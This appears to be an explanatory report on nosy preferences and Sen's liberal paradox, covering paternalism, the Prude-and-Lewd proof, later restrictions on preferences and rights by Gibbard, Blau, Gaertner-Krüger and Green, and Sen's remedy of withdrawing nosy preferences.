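# Nosy preferences, Sen's liberal paradox, and when to override what people say they want

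## Preferences about one's own affairs and preferences about other people's

Social choice theory studies how to turn the preferences of a group's members into a decision for the whole group. One of its long-running problems concerns preferences about other people's lives. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the problem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) through the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you prefer pink walls to white ones, Sen wrote, you should be free to have pink walls, other things in society being equal, even if most of the community would like them to be white. You should likewise be free to sleep on your back or on your belly, however many people have views on it.

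In the theory, each person has a *preference ordering*, a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed. An outcome is a full description of how things stand for everybody, so it includes the colour of your walls and of your neighbour's. Your *personal sphere* covers the matters that liberals think you should decide alone, such as how to sleep or what to read. Majority voting goes wrong in Sen's cases because other people's rankings decide a matter inside your sphere.

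The *Pareto principle*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, looks much safer. It says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, that outcome is socially better. The principle doesn't apply if even one person disagrees, so no majority can use it against you. In *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*, Pedro Schwartz says it appeals to people because it is unanimity "under another garb". Schwartz, an economist who studied under Sen and disagrees with him, also reports the slightly stronger version in Sen's 1970 book, under which an outcome is socially better if one person strictly prefers it and everyone else finds it at least as good. Sen proved that the Pareto principle can conflict with even very small personal spheres because of people's preferences about other people's affairs.

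### A test for nosiness

A *non-nosy preference* concerns matters in one's own personal sphere, and a *nosy preference* concerns matters in someone else's. If two outcomes differ only in one person's personal affairs, anyone else who prefers one to the other has a nosy preference.

Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours, and each will paint a sitting room pink or white. There are four possible outcomes, written with Ana's colour first: (pink, pink), (pink, white), (white, pink) and (white, white). Ana wants pink walls and doesn't care about the colour of Ben's, so she ranks the two outcomes where her room is pink equal first and the other two equal last. Ben's ordering, from best to worst, is (white, white), (white, pink), (pink, white), (pink, pink). He prefers (white, white) to (pink, white), which differ only in the colour of Ana's room, so he has a nosy preference. He also ranks (white, pink)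 above (pink, white), which means he would accept pink walls himself if that kept Ana's white. An ordering doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels, but it can show which of two concerns a person would give up for the other.

This sense of "nosy" is wider than the everyday one in one way and narrower in another. Suppose Ben wants his room to be a different colour from Ana's. If his walls are white, he prefers hers pink, and if his are pink, he prefers hers white. Few people would call him a meddler, since he has no fixed opinion about how Ana should decorate, but he has a nosy preference because he isn't indifferent to her walls. The sense is narrower because prying alone doesn't count. A man who peers through Ana's window every evening is nosy in the everyday sense, but if he doesn't mind what she does in there, he has no nosy preference.

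### Walls, music, smoking and religion

The colour of Ana's indoor walls is easy to classify as her own affair. The colour of the front of her house is harder, because it also changes what her neighbour Ben sees from his window every morning. Each can say that the choice concerns their own life, since Ben lives with the view and Ana lives in the house.

Ana's loud music at midnight keeps Ben awake, so the outcomes with and without it differ in his affairs as well as hers. To that extent, his wish for quiet is about his own life. To test whether it is also partly nosy, we can suppose that Ana puts on headphones, so that Ben can sleep either way. If he still wants her to stop because he can't bear the thought of what she is listening to, that remaining wish is a nosy preference.

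John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in the nineteenth century, based on interests. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) interprets him as holding that an act does not damage someone's interests merely because that person would prefer you not do it. On this reading, Mill would permit some acts that nobody else approves of, provided the disapproval is unconnected to the others' interests. This is more permissive than allowing only acts that leave nobody worse off in their own view. But it is hard to say what an interest is. If the thought of the headphones keeps Ben awake after all, a defender of Ana has to explain why sleep lost to noise should count when sleep lost to disapproval does not.

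Nosy preferences need not be hostile. Suppose a friend smokes alone and outdoors, so that nobody else breathes the smoke, and you would rather she stopped, purely because you want her to live a long time. Your preference is nosy because the outcomes differ in her habits and her health, and you are not indifferent between them. It is also what most people would expect of a friend. The test sorts preferences by their subject matter, and whether anyone should have them or act on them is a separate question. Real motives can be mixed, since you may also dislike the smell or expect to be the one who nurses her, and those preferences are about your own life.

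Whether a preference is nosy can depend on what the person holding it believes. If you want a stranger to convert, though you will never meet her and her worship changes nothing in your day, your preference is nosy. But a believer may hold that God punishes a whole people for the heresy of a few. For that believer, the stranger's religion affects the fate of the community, so wanting her to convert is no nosier than wanting a neighbour to turn the music down. One can reply that the belief is false, but the test for nosiness can't show that.

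### What counts as personal

In all the hard variants, people disagree about whether two outcomes differ *only* in one person's affairs. The test cannot settle this, because applying it requires a prior view of what is personal.

The obvious way to separate a person's own affairs from other people's is by whom an action affects. According to The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*, Mill is traditionally read as saying that self-regarding actions affect only the agent and consenting adults, or at least don't affect others against their wishes. Mill's critics objected that people live in society, so very little of what they do affects only themselves. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Kalle Grill (2012) accepts this objection and adds that others don't necessarily have to leave conduct alone just because it affects only the person herself, since somebody might want to restrict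 it for her protection. He concludes that marking out an area in which a person's choice should be decisive is "largely an unsolved puzzle".

Britain had a public argument of this kind after the Wolfenden committee recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting adults in 1957. According to Grill, the judge Patrick Devlin objected that such acts harm the moral fabric of society and could eventually lead to its disintegration, while the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart supported the committee. Devlin's argument depends on this alleged effect on everybody. If the effect is real, a wish to keep the law is partly a wish about one's own society and one's own future in it, but otherwise it is about as nosy as a preference can be.

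One might try to avoid the puzzle by using people's preferences to determine which matters are personal. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) contains a condition called "Liberalism" that does this. If two options leave everyone except one person equally well off in their own view, whatever the state of the world, and that one person finds the first option at least as good as the second, then society must rank the first at least as high. Nobody has to draw up a list of personal matters, but a choice is protected only as long as no one else cares about it, so a nosy preference about a protected choice is impossible by definition. Once Ben minds what colour Ana paints her walls, the condition no longer protects her choice, although Sen thought she should have protection in exactly that situation.

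Sen's own approach starts by fixing which matters are personal, so it depends on choosing those matters well. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) restates his idea with the colour of a person's wallpaper and finds it sensible when the outcomes specify personal matters like that one. The paper also considers outcomes that are policies on state surveillance. Letting each of two people decide between a pair of those policies would give each of them dictatorial power over some aspect of surveillance, which no liberal wants.

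So whether a preference is nosy depends on what we count as part of the personal sphere. Nearly everyone agrees that sleeping posture belongs there, so the test is useful as it stands. In contested cases, it still helps to separate the dispute over whether something is Ana's business from the dispute over what to do about Ben's preference once they both agree that it is.

### The word "nosy"

Sen used the adjective "nosey" in 1970, but for people rather than preferences. In the opening paragraph of his paper, he imagines a majority "nosey enough to feel that you must sleep on your back", and Schwartz says Sen called this attitude "nosiness". It is less clear who first wrote of a "nosy preference", but philosophers were using the phrase by the time of Keith Graham's *Are All Preferences Nosy?* (2000), which questions whether any preference is free of the features that people object to in nosy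 ones. The problem itself comes from Sen. Some economists write "meddlesome" instead of "nosy", and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote of "external" preferences. Both terms differ slightly in meaning from "nosy".

### Helping someone, and what they want

So far, Ben has only had wishes. Anyone in a position to help another person, whether as a friend, a doctor or an official, faces a further difficulty. For example, the friend who smokes might ask you to buy her a packet of cigarettes on your way over.

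A smoker's *stated preference* is what she says she wants. She may choose differently, as when she says she has quit and then lights a cigarette. Her *informed preference* is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. It may differ from her stated preference if, for example, she wrongly believes that her brand is harmless. A helper can observe what she says and does but has to infer her informed preference, and that guess may be biased toward the helper's own tastes.

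*Paternalism* is interfering with or steering a person for that person's own good without following their wishes. Grill finds three conditions in most definitions. The act must interfere with the person, so greeting her in the street does not count. She must not have consented, so a surgeon who removes an organ with the patient's genuine consent is not a paternalist. And the motive, or perhaps the justification, must be the good of the person interfered with. Many definitions add that the paternalist thinks she is in some way superior. On the usual view, then, you are being paternalistic if you hide your friend's cigarettes but not if you argue with her about her smoking.

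The interference condition for paternalism, like the idea of nosiness, presupposes a view of the personal sphere, that is, of what is a person's own to decide. Grill observes that people often want to decide things that mainly concern others and are not theirs to control. If you stop Ben from choosing the colour of Ana's walls, even for his own good, it is doubtful that you have interfered with him in the relevant sense.

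An act can also have mixed reasons. A ban on drunk driving has a paternalistic reason, protecting drunk drivers, and a non-paternalistic one, protecting other road users. Some philosophers therefore call reasons paternalistic, rather than acts. Steering people's choices is another borderline case. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend what they call libertarian paternalism, in which someone designs a choice, for example by setting the default retirement plan, so that people tend to choose well while every option stays open. Grill holds that such a design is not paternalism in the normal sense if it truly interferes with nobody. The definition above is broader and includes such designs when they go against what people want.

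This report uses two terms, neither of them standard, for two ways of helping. *Liberal assistance* is helping a person in the way they say they want, such as buying a friend the packet of cigarettes they asked for. *Illiberal assistance* is helping a person in a way that overrides what they say they want, such as bringing the friend nicotine patches instead.

The terms "liberal assistance" and "illiberal assistance" are descriptive and imply neither approval nor blame. Someone who helps Ben repaint Ana's sitting room while she is away gives him liberal assistance. A doctor who transfuses an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, knowing that her religion forbids it and that she has refused it, gives illiberal assistance, though it may save the patient's life.

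Illiberal assistance also differs from paternalism. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering for their island, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said once the singing began. When they refuse to untie him, they override what he is saying now and follow what he said before. Grill reports that philosophers either do not count this as paternalism or treat it as a special case, "self-paternalism". Whether the sailors' help is illiberal, though, depends on which of his stated preferences is used to judge it. It is illiberal by his latest request but liberal by his earlier instruction.

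The remaining questions are how a society, or anyone who decides on behalf of several people, should treat preferences about other people's lives, and when a helper may set aside what the person being helped has asked for. They are connected, because a request for help can itself express a nosy preference, as Ben's would. But someone could consistently give Ben's opinion of Ana's walls no weight and still think it right to hide a friend's cigarettes, or give his opinion some weight and refuse ever to hide the cigarettes.

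## Sen's proof that personal liberty and unanimous preference can conflict

Sen's theorem is about rules for turning individual preferences into a social one. You feed in everybody's preference ordering, and the rule gives a social ranking of each pair of outcomes. The social preference doesn't have to be tidy, but in any set of available outcomes there must be at least one that no other beats, since otherwise society would have no best choice. Sen asked whether any such rule could meet three conditions:

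- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule must work for every combination of orderings that people might have, including spiteful and eccentric ones.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every person strictly prefers one outcome to another, the rule must rank it higher. This is the milder version of the Pareto principle, which doesn't apply if even one person is indifferent.
- *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people must each be *decisive* over at least one pair of outcomes. If you are decisive over x and y, society must rank x above y when you prefer x, and y above x when you prefer y, whatever anyone else thinks.

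The theorem is that no rule meets all three.

Minimal liberalism requires only that two people each have one protected choice, while most liberals want everyone to have a whole range of them. Sen needed two people because a version with one would allow a dictator, who is decisive over every pair of alternatives. The condition also doesn't mention personal spheres, so it concerns liberty only if the protected pairs are well chosen.

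### One book and two possible readers

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel whose British publisher was tried for obscenity in 1960. Two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, face three possible outcomes: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

Prude's first choice is that nobody reads the book, and his last is that Lewd reads it. His second is to read it himself, because he would rather suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads the book, because she would enjoy the thought of him having to read it more than she would enjoy reading it herself. Her second is to read it herself, and her last is that nobody reads it.

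What a person reads belongs to their personal sphere, so Prude is decisive over whether he reads the book or nobody does, and Lewd is decisive over whether she reads it or nobody does. The social ranking follows in three steps:

1. Lewd prefers reading the book to nobody reading it. By her right, "Lewd reads" is socially better than "nobody reads".
2. Prude prefers nobody reading the book to reading it himself. By his right, "nobody reads" is socially better than "Prude reads".
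3. Both of them rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". By the Pareto principle, "Prude reads" is socially better than "Lewd reads".

So "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads", which beats "Prude reads", which beats "Lewd reads". Whichever outcome society picks, another one beats it. If a planner respects both rights and gives the book to Lewd, Lewd and Prude would both prefer that Prude read it. If the planner gives it to Prude instead, Prude has to read a book he would rather leave unread, which violates his right to decide.

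### The proof when the protected pairs are separate

In the book example, "nobody reads" belongs to both protected pairs. Someone might suspect that this overlap causes the trouble, but the conflict also arises when the pairs have nothing in common. Take four outcomes v, x, y and z. Person 1 is decisive over x and y, and person 2 is decisive over z and v. Suppose that they have these orderings:

- Person 1: v > x > y > z
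- Person 2: y > z > v > x

Both people prefer v to x, so by the Pareto principle v is socially better than x. Person 1 prefers x to y, and that choice is up to her, so x is better than y. Both prefer y to z, so y is better than z. Person 2 prefers z to v, and that choice is up to him, so z is better than v. The social preference is therefore a cycle, v > x > y > z > v, and again every outcome is worse than another.

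In the last case, both people are decisive over the same pair. If they disagree about it, the rule cannot follow both preferences, so the contradiction arises even without the Pareto principle. If the society has more than two members, we can suppose that the others all share the unanimous preferences used in the proof, because unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for every combination of orderings.

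The proof uses only one direction of each person's right. Person 1 needs the power to put x above y when she prefers x, but she doesn't need the power to put y above x. Sen therefore gives a still weaker version of the condition, in which two people each have a one-way power. The two powers must not raise the same outcome or lower the same outcome. If both could only raise x, for instance, they would never conflict.

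The same cycle also arises outside the theory of liberty. In *The preference lattice*, Curello and Sinander (2020) studied how to combine preferences when some outcomes have priority over others, meaning that one person's support is enough to rank them higher. Nobody in their problem has a protected pair, but their example gives two people exactly the orderings above and produces the same cycle.

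### Assumptions that Sen did without

The best-known result in social choice theory is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, any rule for ranking them that satisfies unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle and two further conditions must make someone a dictator. People who dislike Arrow's conclusion usually reject one of those two further conditions, but rejecting either one does not avoid Sen's result.

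Sen's proof doesn't require the social preference to be *transitive*, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, x must be better than z. Critics of that requirement argue that a society is not a person and needn't have such orderly preferences, but their objection doesn't affect his proof. He never infers from the first two steps of the book example that "Lewd reads" must be better than "Prude reads". He only points out that each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others.

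The conflict also arises if a rule only picks one or more winners, without ranking the options. Lewd's right rules out "nobody reads", Prude's right rules out "Prude reads", and the Pareto principle rules out "Lewd reads", so no option is left. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) contains this form of the theorem: with more than two options and at least two people, no rule for choosing winners is both Pareto and liberal.

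Arrow's other condition, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires society's ranking of two outcomes to depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they place a third. Many voting methods violate it, including those that give each option points for its place on every ballot. Sen's theorem doesn't assume this condition either. Under the theorem's own conditions, one person's ranking of a protected pair settles society's ranking of that pair, and unanimity settles some other pairs. But the rule can rank everything else by any method, including a points system, and the conflict remains.

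### How much nosiness it takes

Prude and Lewd both have nosy preferences in the book example, since each minds what the other reads. To see whether any nosiness on both sides produces the conflict, we need to vary the strength of these preferences. The book example makes this difficult because at most one person can read the single copy. The two choices are therefore not independent, as *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out, unlike two people's choices of bathroom paint.

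So we give Prude and Lewd a copy each. Each decides whether to read it, which gives four outcomes. Prude loses 1 if he reads it and loses *w* if Lewd does. Lewd gains 1 if she reads it and gains *w* if Prude does. The number *w* measures how much each cares about the other's reading compared with their own. The table gives Prude's payoff first.

| Outcome | Payoffs | If *w* = 2 | If *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
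| Nobody reads | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Only Lewd reads | (−*w*, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Only Prude reads | (−1, *w*) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Both read | (−1 − *w*, 1 + *w*) | (−3, 3) | (−1.5, 1.5) |

Prude gains 1 by leaving his copy shut, whatever Lewd does, and Lewd gains 1 by opening hers, whatever Prude does. So free choice leads to only Lewd reading, with payoffs (−*w*, 1). If only Prude read instead, the payoffs would be (−1, *w*). Both prefer this swap if *w* is greater than 1, because Prude then loses 1 instead of *w* and Lewd gets *w* instead of 1.

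When *w* is 2, both prefer the swap to the result of free choice, which is Sen's conflict. When *w* is 0.5, Prude still dislikes Lewd reading the book, but he dislikes reading it himself twice as much. Lewd still likes the idea of Prude reading it, but he would rather read it himself. Both therefore prefer the result of free choice to the swap, and no other outcome is better for both. So two people can both have nosy preferences without a conflict if each cares more about their own reading than about the other's.

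The case where *w* is 2 is a *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard game theory example of two people who each do what is best for themselves and end up with a result both like less than another possible one. Prude "cooperates" by reading and Lewd by not reading. Prude does best if only Lewd cooperates (0), next best if both do (−1), worse if neither does (−2), and worst if only Prude does (−3). With the roles swapped, Lewd's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the usual story the prisoners harm each other through long jail sentences, while here the only harm comes from thinking about what somebody else is reading.

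The numbers represent only each person's ordering of the four outcomes, so they don't compare Prude's feelings with Lewd's. Prude and Lewd could have different values of *w*, but both would have to exceed 1 for the conflict to arise. If Prude's is 2 and Lewd's is 0.5, he would welcome the swap but she would refuse it, so the Pareto principle wouldn't apply. Ben is in Prude's position, since he would accept pink walls himself to keep Ana's white. But Ana doesn't care about Ben's walls and has no reason to give up her pink ones, so Ben's nosiness alone can't create a conflict between unanimous preference and her right.

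### When rights conflict with each other

The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *A Pareto Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), found that broader rights than Sen's can conflict even without the Pareto principle. Sen gave two people one protected pair of outcomes each. A liberal would naturally go further and let a person decide between *any* two outcomes that differ only in her own affairs. With two rooms and two colours, Ana would decide the colour of her walls whether Ben's are pink or white, and Ben would have the same right over his.

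Suppose that Ana wants her room to match Ben's, and Ben wants his to differ from Ana's. With Ana's colour first, their rights give four rankings:

- (pink, pink) is better than (white, pink), because Ana wants to match.
- (white, pink) is better than (white, white), because Ben wants to differ.
- (white, white) is better than (pink, white), because Ana wants to match.
- (pink, white) is better than (pink, pink), because Ben wants to differ.

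These rankings form a cycle, although no step relies on unanimity. Ana would keep repainting to match Ben, and Ben would keep repainting to differ from her. The cycle arises because each person's preference about their own walls depends on the other's walls, though neither is a meddler in the everyday sense.

Gibbard's proposed solution was to protect only *unconditional* preferences. Ana would have a right to pink rather than white walls only if she prefers pink whatever colour Ben chooses. Rights of this kind can't conflict with one another. Each time someone exercises one, they get something they prefer in their own sphere, and everyone else's sphere stays the same. Because these preferences don't depend on what others choose, a series of such steps can never lead back to where it started.

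The repair leaves Ana's choice about her walls unprotected, because she wants to match Ben and so has no unconditional preference about them. That seems wrong, since someone who likes to dress differently from her colleagues is surely as entitled to choose her own clothes as someone who always wears grey.

The repair also doesn't resolve Sen's conflict. When *w* is 2, Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read, whatever the other does. These preferences are unconditional, so they keep their protection, yet both people still prefer the swap. Gibbard then proposed that people can waive their rights.

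### Preferences that remove the conflict

Sen later proposed weakening the Pareto principle so that it ignores certain nosy preferences. Another way out is to keep both the principle and the rights but give up unrestricted domain, since people may seldom have orderings like Prude's and Lewd's. How much would we have to assume about people's orderings to rule out the conflict?

The conflict cannot arise if nobody has nosy preferences. Each step that someone takes by right then makes that person better off in their own view and leaves everyone else indifferent, and each unanimous step makes everyone better off. These steps cannot form a cycle, because returning to the starting outcome would have to leave somebody better off than they were in that same outcome. This condition is much stronger than necessary, because the conflict also cannot arise when *w* is 0.5.

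#### Meddlesome preferences

The economist Julian Blau, in *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), looked for the preferences that cause the conflict and called them "meddlesome". His definition relies on the fact that a ranking sometimes shows which of two preferences is stronger, without using numbers. If you rank v > x > y > z, the gap between v and z includes the gap between x and y and more, so your preference for v over z must be stronger than your preference for x over y. Roughly, you are meddlesome if you disagree with someone else about their protected pair and your preference over that pair is stronger, in this sense, than your preference over your own.

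In a society of two people, each with one protected pair of outcomes, Sen's conflict arises only if *both* people are meddlesome. Unanimous steps agree with both people's orderings, and a step taken by person 1's right agrees with person 1's ordering. A cycle that used only person 1's right would therefore be a cycle in her own preferences, which have none. The same holds for person 2, so the cycle must use both rights, with x above y by person 1's and z above v by person 2's. To close it, both people must prefer y to z and v to x, unless some of these outcomes are the same. Person 1 must then rank v > x > y > z and person 2 must rank y > z > v > x, as in the proof above, so each person ranks their own pair between the two outcomes in the other's pair.

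One tolerant person out of two is enough to prevent the conflict. This fits the book example, where the conflict arises only if both values of *w* exceed 1.

The result doesn't hold for three people. Suppose that Ana, Ben and their neighbour Chloe each enjoy a glass of wine alone in the evening, and each would rather the other two didn't drink. Each person loses 1 by giving up wine and gains 0.75 for each of the others who gives it up. Each cares more about their own drinking than about either neighbour's, so nobody is meddlesome toward anyone else. If each person decides alone, all three drink, and each gets 0. If all three abstained, each would lose 1 and gain 1.5, a net gain of 0.5. All three prefer that outcome, but each person's own right to drink prevents it.

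Starting from the outcome where everyone drinks, we can follow the cycle in full:

1. By Ana's right, "everyone drinks" is better than "only Ana abstains".
2. By Ben's right, "only Ana abstains" is better than "Ana and Ben abstain".
3. By Chloe's right, "Ana and Ben abstain" is better than "everyone abstains".
4. By the Pareto principle, "everyone abstains" is better than "everyone drinks".

The conflict depends on the sum of a person's nosy preferences. With three people, it arises once each neighbour's conduct matters more than half as much to you as your own. With *n* people who are alike in this way, the threshold is 1/(*n* − 1), or 0.01 in a village of 101. Sen's conflict can therefore arise in a large society among people less peculiar than Prude and Lewd. Mild disapproval is enough, provided that it is widespread and everyone would accept the same restriction to impose it on the others.

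#### Self-supporting preferences

Wulf Gaertner and Lorenz Krüger's *Self-Supporting Preferences and Individual Rights* (1981) proposes a restriction on preferences that works for any number of people. Roughly, a person's preferences are *self-supporting* if she would never give up what she wants in her own sphere to change what happens in other people's. If Ana would rather drink than abstain, she must rank every outcome in which she drinks above every outcome in which she abstains, however many neighbours she could reform by abstaining.

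If nothing elsewhere can make up for a person getting something she likes less in her own sphere, and this is true of everyone, a unanimous preference can't override anyone's free choice. Suppose each person chooses what she likes best in her own sphere. Any outcome in which somebody chooses differently gives at least one person something she likes less in her own sphere. She prefers the original outcome, so the preference for the other one isn't unanimous.

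Gaertner and Krüger's assumption that preferences are self-supporting is a strong one, because it rules out a willingness to make sacrifices for other people's good as well as for the pleasure of controlling them. If you would happily give up your evening wine to get your friend to stop smoking, your preferences are not self-supporting, although nobody would call you intolerant. Parents who would eat sprouts to get their children to eat them would also fail the test.

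#### Nonmalevolent preferences

Edward Green takes a different approach in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, which allows people to care a great deal about one another but restricts how they do so. Each person has interests as well as preferences. Green counts a change as permissible by Mill's standard if some group of people favours it and it damages the interests of nobody outside the group. A change that everyone favours always passes this test, because the group can include everyone, leaving nobody outside it. On Green's reading of Mill, some changes that outsiders merely dislike also pass.

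Green then asks when such outsiders would exist. He assumes that people's preferences depend only on their own and others' interests. He also assumes a special kind of non-paternalism: if a change is at least as good for your own interests, and everyone else likes it at least as much as the status quo, then so do you. Suppose everyone except Ben favours a change that doesn't damage his interests. Ben must then like it at least as much as the status quo, so it has unanimous support.

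When there are several outsiders, Ben might oppose a harmless change only because Chloe opposes it, while Chloe opposes it only because Ben does. Green's further conditions exclude such standoffs. Outcomes must vary continuously. Everyone must agree on how much a change affects a given person's interests, for example whether moving from a hovel to a cottage matters more to him than moving from a mansion to a palace. There must also be at least one possible change that serves everybody's interests and everybody prefers. Green proves that under these conditions, Mill's standard and the Pareto principle permit exactly the same changes.

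Earlier theorems of this kind, some of them Green's own, assumed *nonmalevolence*, meaning that nobody objects to a change that leaves everyone's interests at least as well served. Green shows that, given his other conditions, nonmalevolence is equivalent to the existence of a change that benefits and pleases everyone. One of his examples shows why the other conditions matter. Two people each value their own interest at 2 per unit and resent the other's at 1 per unit. If both advance by one unit, both are pleased, since each gains 2 and loses 1. But if only one advances, the other objects, even though his own interest is unchanged. Mill would permit that change, but the Pareto principle doesn't support it because one person objects.

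Suppose it is in Prude's interest not to read the book and in Lewd's interest to read it. When Lewd reads her copy, she benefits and Prude's interests are unaffected, yet Prude objects. This makes him malevolent in Green's sense. Lewd is malevolent too, because she is sorry when Prude doesn't have to read the book. Both are malevolent for any *w* above zero, including 0.5, where there was no conflict. So nonmalevolence is a stronger condition than is needed to avoid conflict between them.

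Prude might object that he bears Lewd no ill will and thinks the book will corrupt her. If so, he disagrees about what is in her interest, and Green's theorem doesn't settle that kind of disagreement. It assumes that each person prefers whatever serves her own interest when nobody else's is at stake. This allows people to be generous to one another, but it rules out the friend who smokes against her own interest and anyone who worries that she does.

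#### Depending on other people's tolerance

All these restrictions make your liberty depend on what other people happen to want. Whether that is acceptable depends on what you think liberty is. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a *republican* account, on which you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you at will, whether or not they want to. A slave with a kindly master is therefore still unfree. Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that republican freedom is formally very close to Sen's minimal liberalism and runs into a version of the same paradox. He adds that a republican can't easily escape the paradox by restricting the preferences people may have. This is unsurprising, because freedom that depends on your neighbours staying tolerant looks much like the slave's, which depends on the master staying kind.

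### Protecting only what nobody else minds

One can also avoid the conflict by shrinking people's rights instead of restricting their preferences. In 1971, Hillinger and Lapham claimed that Sen had misunderstood liberalism. They saw no general presumption in favour of free choice once a person's choice affects the welfare of others, and they held that a choice affects others' welfare if they dislike it. A liberal who accepted this could also accept the Pareto principle without contradiction.

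Sen replied that this version of liberalism is an "empty box", consistent with the Pareto principle only because it adds nothing to it. It defends your freedom to read a book or wear a dress only as long as nobody objects, but people usually need liberals to defend a freedom when somebody does object. He conceded that calling his own condition "liberalism" was open to dispute, but said the name didn't matter to the proof as long as many people hold the value that the condition expresses.

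Sen's reply also applies to the "Liberalism" condition in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, which covers only choices that leave everyone else indifferent. If Ana finds pink walls at least as good as white and nobody else cares, then everybody finds pink at least as good. The paper's Pareto principle, which covers weak as well as strict preferences, already requires society to agree. So the condition is weaker than that principle and can't conflict with it.

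Even this modest condition has a surprising consequence when people are uncertain about the future. Kensei Nakamura considers people who hold several beliefs about how likely various events are and find some of them more plausible than others. He assumes that for each person, some pair of outcomes matters to that person alone. He then combines the Liberalism condition with a Pareto principle that applies only to outcomes without uncertainty. Under these conditions, society must evaluate outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities, numbers that represent how much each person likes each outcome. An acceptable social preference exists only if some belief is most plausible to everyone with a positive weight. If Ana's single most plausible belief is that the chance of rain is 50 percent and Ben's is that it is 51 percent, one of them must get a weight of zero.

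This trouble comes from differing beliefs, not nosiness, but it exposes a weakness in the Liberalism condition. If Ben gets the zero weight, society ranks all outcomes that differ only in his affairs as ties. The condition requires only that society rank what Ben prefers *at least as high*, and a tie satisfies that. So a society could ignore Ben's preferences completely, even about the colour of his shirt, and still count as liberal. Under Sen's condition, by contrast, if a decisive person strictly prefers a blue shirt, society must rank the blue shirt strictly higher.

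## The view that nosy preferences should be discounted

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill discussed people who feel injured by any conduct they find distasteful. His example was a religious bigot who, when accused of ignoring other people's religious feelings, replies that they ignore his by continuing their abominable worship. Mill answered that a person's feeling for his own opinion is not on a par with someone else's offence at it, just as an owner's desire to keep a purse is not on a par with a thief's desire to take it.

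Nobody would decide whether a thief or the owner should keep a purse by comparing how strongly each wants it. Mill thought that a person's opinions and tastes belong to them just as a purse does. But this comparison won't persuade a bigot who denies that worship is each person's own business. A defender of Mill has to explain why a wish about one's own life should outrank an equally strong wish about somebody else's.

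One answer is that a desire's strength doesn't measure its moral importance. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that even if nothing matters unless somebody wants it, things needn't matter in proportion to how much people want them. They imagine a man who doesn't want to read a book and wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it. He has a right to decide about his own reading but not about hers, so we can give his weaker wish more importance. They admit this has an awkward consequence. If Ana wants pink walls only slightly, her wish may count for a great deal, but if she stops caring, its importance drops at once to nothing.

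Another argument starts from the traditional utilitarian method of adding up everyone's satisfaction and favouring the outcome with the largest total. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) repeats the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that finds even the knowledge of a minority's presence disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, the total may favour removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that no real majority feels strongly enough for this to happen. Chang answers that nobody has to feel very strongly if enough people feel the same way. He adds that prejudice could easily tip a close decision about segregation or immigration, and that such cases are realistic.

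Giving prejudice less weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose removal would reduce the satisfaction of each of ten people by 1,000 units and increase that of each member of the majority by 1. A majority of 10,001 is then enough to justify it. If we count the majority's satisfaction at a tenth of its value, a majority of 100,001 is enough. Chang therefore thinks such preferences should get no weight.

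Mill was a utilitarian, so it is puzzling that he didn't think enough offence could outweigh one person's liberty. Tarrant (2004), in *Did John Stuart Mill Reconcile Commitment to Liberty*, argues that Mill meant more by utility than satisfying the preferences people already have. People develop better preferences by making their own choices and mistakes, and afterwards they wouldn't go back. Socrates, for example, is harder to satisfy than a fool, but he has known both conditions and prefers his own. On this account, if the neighbours choose the colour of Ana's walls, she loses both the colour she wanted and some practice in working out what she likes. Ben loses nothing similar by putting up with pink. This is a good reason to leave people alone in general, but a weaker reason to give Ben's feelings no weight in every case, since people learn nothing from some choices.

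### Withdrawing one's own preferences

Sen's remedy, in *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), is to apply the Pareto principle only to the preferences that people want counted, which lets them discount their own nosy preferences. People can have a preference without wanting it to count in a social decision. You might wish that your sister would leave her husband and still be appalled if a court took your wish into account.

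The economist Kotaro Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, a collection of his papers, reconstructs the remedy in an article that first appeared in 1978. He calls a person a *liberal* if they want their preferences to count only where these are compatible with what everyone prefers within their own protected sphere. With a single copy of the book, and Prude as the liberal, the procedure works like this:

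1. Only one ranking of the three outcomes fits what Prude and Lewd each prefer within their own sphere. "Lewd reads" comes first, then "nobody reads", then "Prude reads".
2. Prude compares this ranking with his own ordering. The two agree only that "nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads", so he asks for that preference alone to count. He withdraws his preference for reading the book himself rather than letting Lewd read it.
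3. The Pareto principle now has nothing to work on, because Prude and Lewd no longer share a preference that both want counted. Lewd gets the book.

Prude still dislikes the result, but he keeps his right not to read. If Lewd is the liberal instead, she withdraws her preference for making Prude read, and she still gets the book.

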